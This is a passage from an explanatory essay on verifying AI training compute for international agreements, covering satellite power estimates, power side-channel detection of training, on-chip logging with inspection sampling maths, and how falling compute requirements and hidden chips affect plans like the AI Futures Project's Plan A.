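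199,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 = 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about the estimated training compute of Grok 4, from a site with roughly an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. With that margin of error and utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, the total could be between 3.3 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

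A mistake about the type of chip could matter more. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. That would be 2.7 times as much computing per megawatt as today, so the same power reading could correspond to very different amounts of compute. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can also throw off the estimate. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, far too high for its size.

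### Why capacity doesn't reveal a single run

The 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Omaha is what the site could do in 90 days if all its chips were used for training. Epoch AI describes Google DeepMind only as a possible user, and overhead images don't show how the users divide the chips among training, experiments and customers' requests.

The uncertainty is larger for a whole company. OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could do about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training that year, and final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of its research spending in 2024. If both shares applied, final runs would have used about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or a twentieth of the total, across all the models trained in that period.

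Capacity is therefore much better for ruling out a large run than for proving one. A company with 1,000 H100s could not have done 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, because the chips would have done only 1.5 × 10^25 even at their full 8-bit speed. If OpenAI declared a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, its capacity would show only that the number was possible.

Power measurements taken inside a data centre can help show whether its chips are training models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. In each, the chip was training or running one of 17 language models, or doing one of 25 other things, such as sitting idle. A classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had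 not seen before. Training stands out mainly because the optimiser's update, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic, briefly lowers the power draw.

Their sensor belongs to the auditor, so the auditor doesn't have to trust readings from the operator's software. But they tested only one GPU, and detection was less reliable in some tests where the operator tried to disguise training. The method also can't distinguish a final run from experiments, because experiments are mostly training too.

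### Recording training on the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips record evidence of each training run. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) At random moments, a chip's firmware, the low-level software built into it, would copy the model parameters in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and store the hash where the owner couldn't change it.

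For every hash, the developer would have to supply a training transcript containing the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then check, without seeing the confidential contents directly, that this training would have produced the recorded parameters. The transcript would show how much compute the run had used. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that inspectors would know which ones existed.

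Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction q of all chips holds evidence of a run, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all lack it is (1 − q)^s. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run:

s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q)

A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 30 days would need about 49,000 H100s if the chips worked at full speed, as Shavit assumes. That is 0.49 per cent of a world stock of ten million. If each chip saves its memory once every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will hold evidence of it. That makes q about 0.47 per cent and s about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year. Chips in real runs work below full speed, so a run needs more of them for the same work and is easier to detect.

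| Size of run to detect | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These numbers apply to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a copy made before the run crossed the threshold doesn't prove a violation. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimates about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 inspectors in 2021.

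The scheme has large gaps. Many chips already sold lack the security features it needs. Shavit also knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would have exempted some chips for that reason. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that external sensors could eventually help make this distinction.

### What exists so far

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could start on these three sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical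 layers can be circumvented until there is substantial progress on problems such as tamper-proof enclosures.

The most advanced on-chip feature is the trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Nvidia's H100 has one, and in principle a developer could use it to prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions don't yet support work spread over several GPUs, so they can't be used for large training runs.

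Simpler measures are closer to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, because fences and cameras are already standard. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Neither estimate comes from a trial on a working frontier cluster.

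### When one large site is no longer necessary

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make it easier to spread a run over several sites, which Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 could make compute harder to detect. A satellite estimate for one site becomes a weaker guide to the largest possible run, and a rule that covers only single large clusters, like part of the 2023 American order, would miss more training. Training across sites doesn't reduce the number of operations, though, so the chips still appear in records of sales, ownership and rental. Regulators would have to count a developer's chips across all sites, and tracking chips becomes more useful than looking for buildings.

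### When strong models need less compute

Falling compute requirements are a more serious problem, because they affect every kind of evidence. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 37,000 H100s for 90 days. If methods keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, a model of the same quality would need about 12,000 chips after one year and 4,000 after two. By then the site would be smaller than the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. In Shavit's table, the number of inspections rises about thirteenfold when the run to be detected shrinks from 1.27 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

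Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips remains workable at lower thresholds because the few factories that make them are easy to watch. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began.

This matters for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI has traced a far smaller share, but governments could use the manufacturers' customer records. The project calculates that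 a country hiding the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The commenter backslashN questioned this margin because Anthropic had said that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP. Plan A would publish advances in training methods, assuming that both sides are monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less compute, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and publishing the methods helps their operators too. Another commenter concluded that the slowdown could not last as long as the plan assumes.

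The arithmetic supports some of this concern. If 1.5 per cent of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China went unfound, about 17,000 chips would be unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, together they could do about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for one training run larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But one final run a year would leave little compute for experiments, which usually take several times as much as the final run, or for running the finished model at scale. The danger depends on how much compute the worrying abilities require, and Vladimir Nesov's estimates imply at least 10^26 FLOP for models as strong as Anthropic's best.

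The AI Futures Project accepts that the margin is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the project's team had different intuitions about hidden projects. The plan also has a time limit, because the project expects that no such agreement could be verified once dangerous models could be trained on university-scale hardware. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement, suggested that a small laboratory might find a new approach that needs little compute, but thought this unlikely, estimating that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing.

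Shavit expected the most worrying runs to remain near the frontier, where a few thousand inspections a year would be enough. If so, governments could keep enforcing a limit on the largest runs for a long time, while a ban on any particular capability would become harder to enforce every year.
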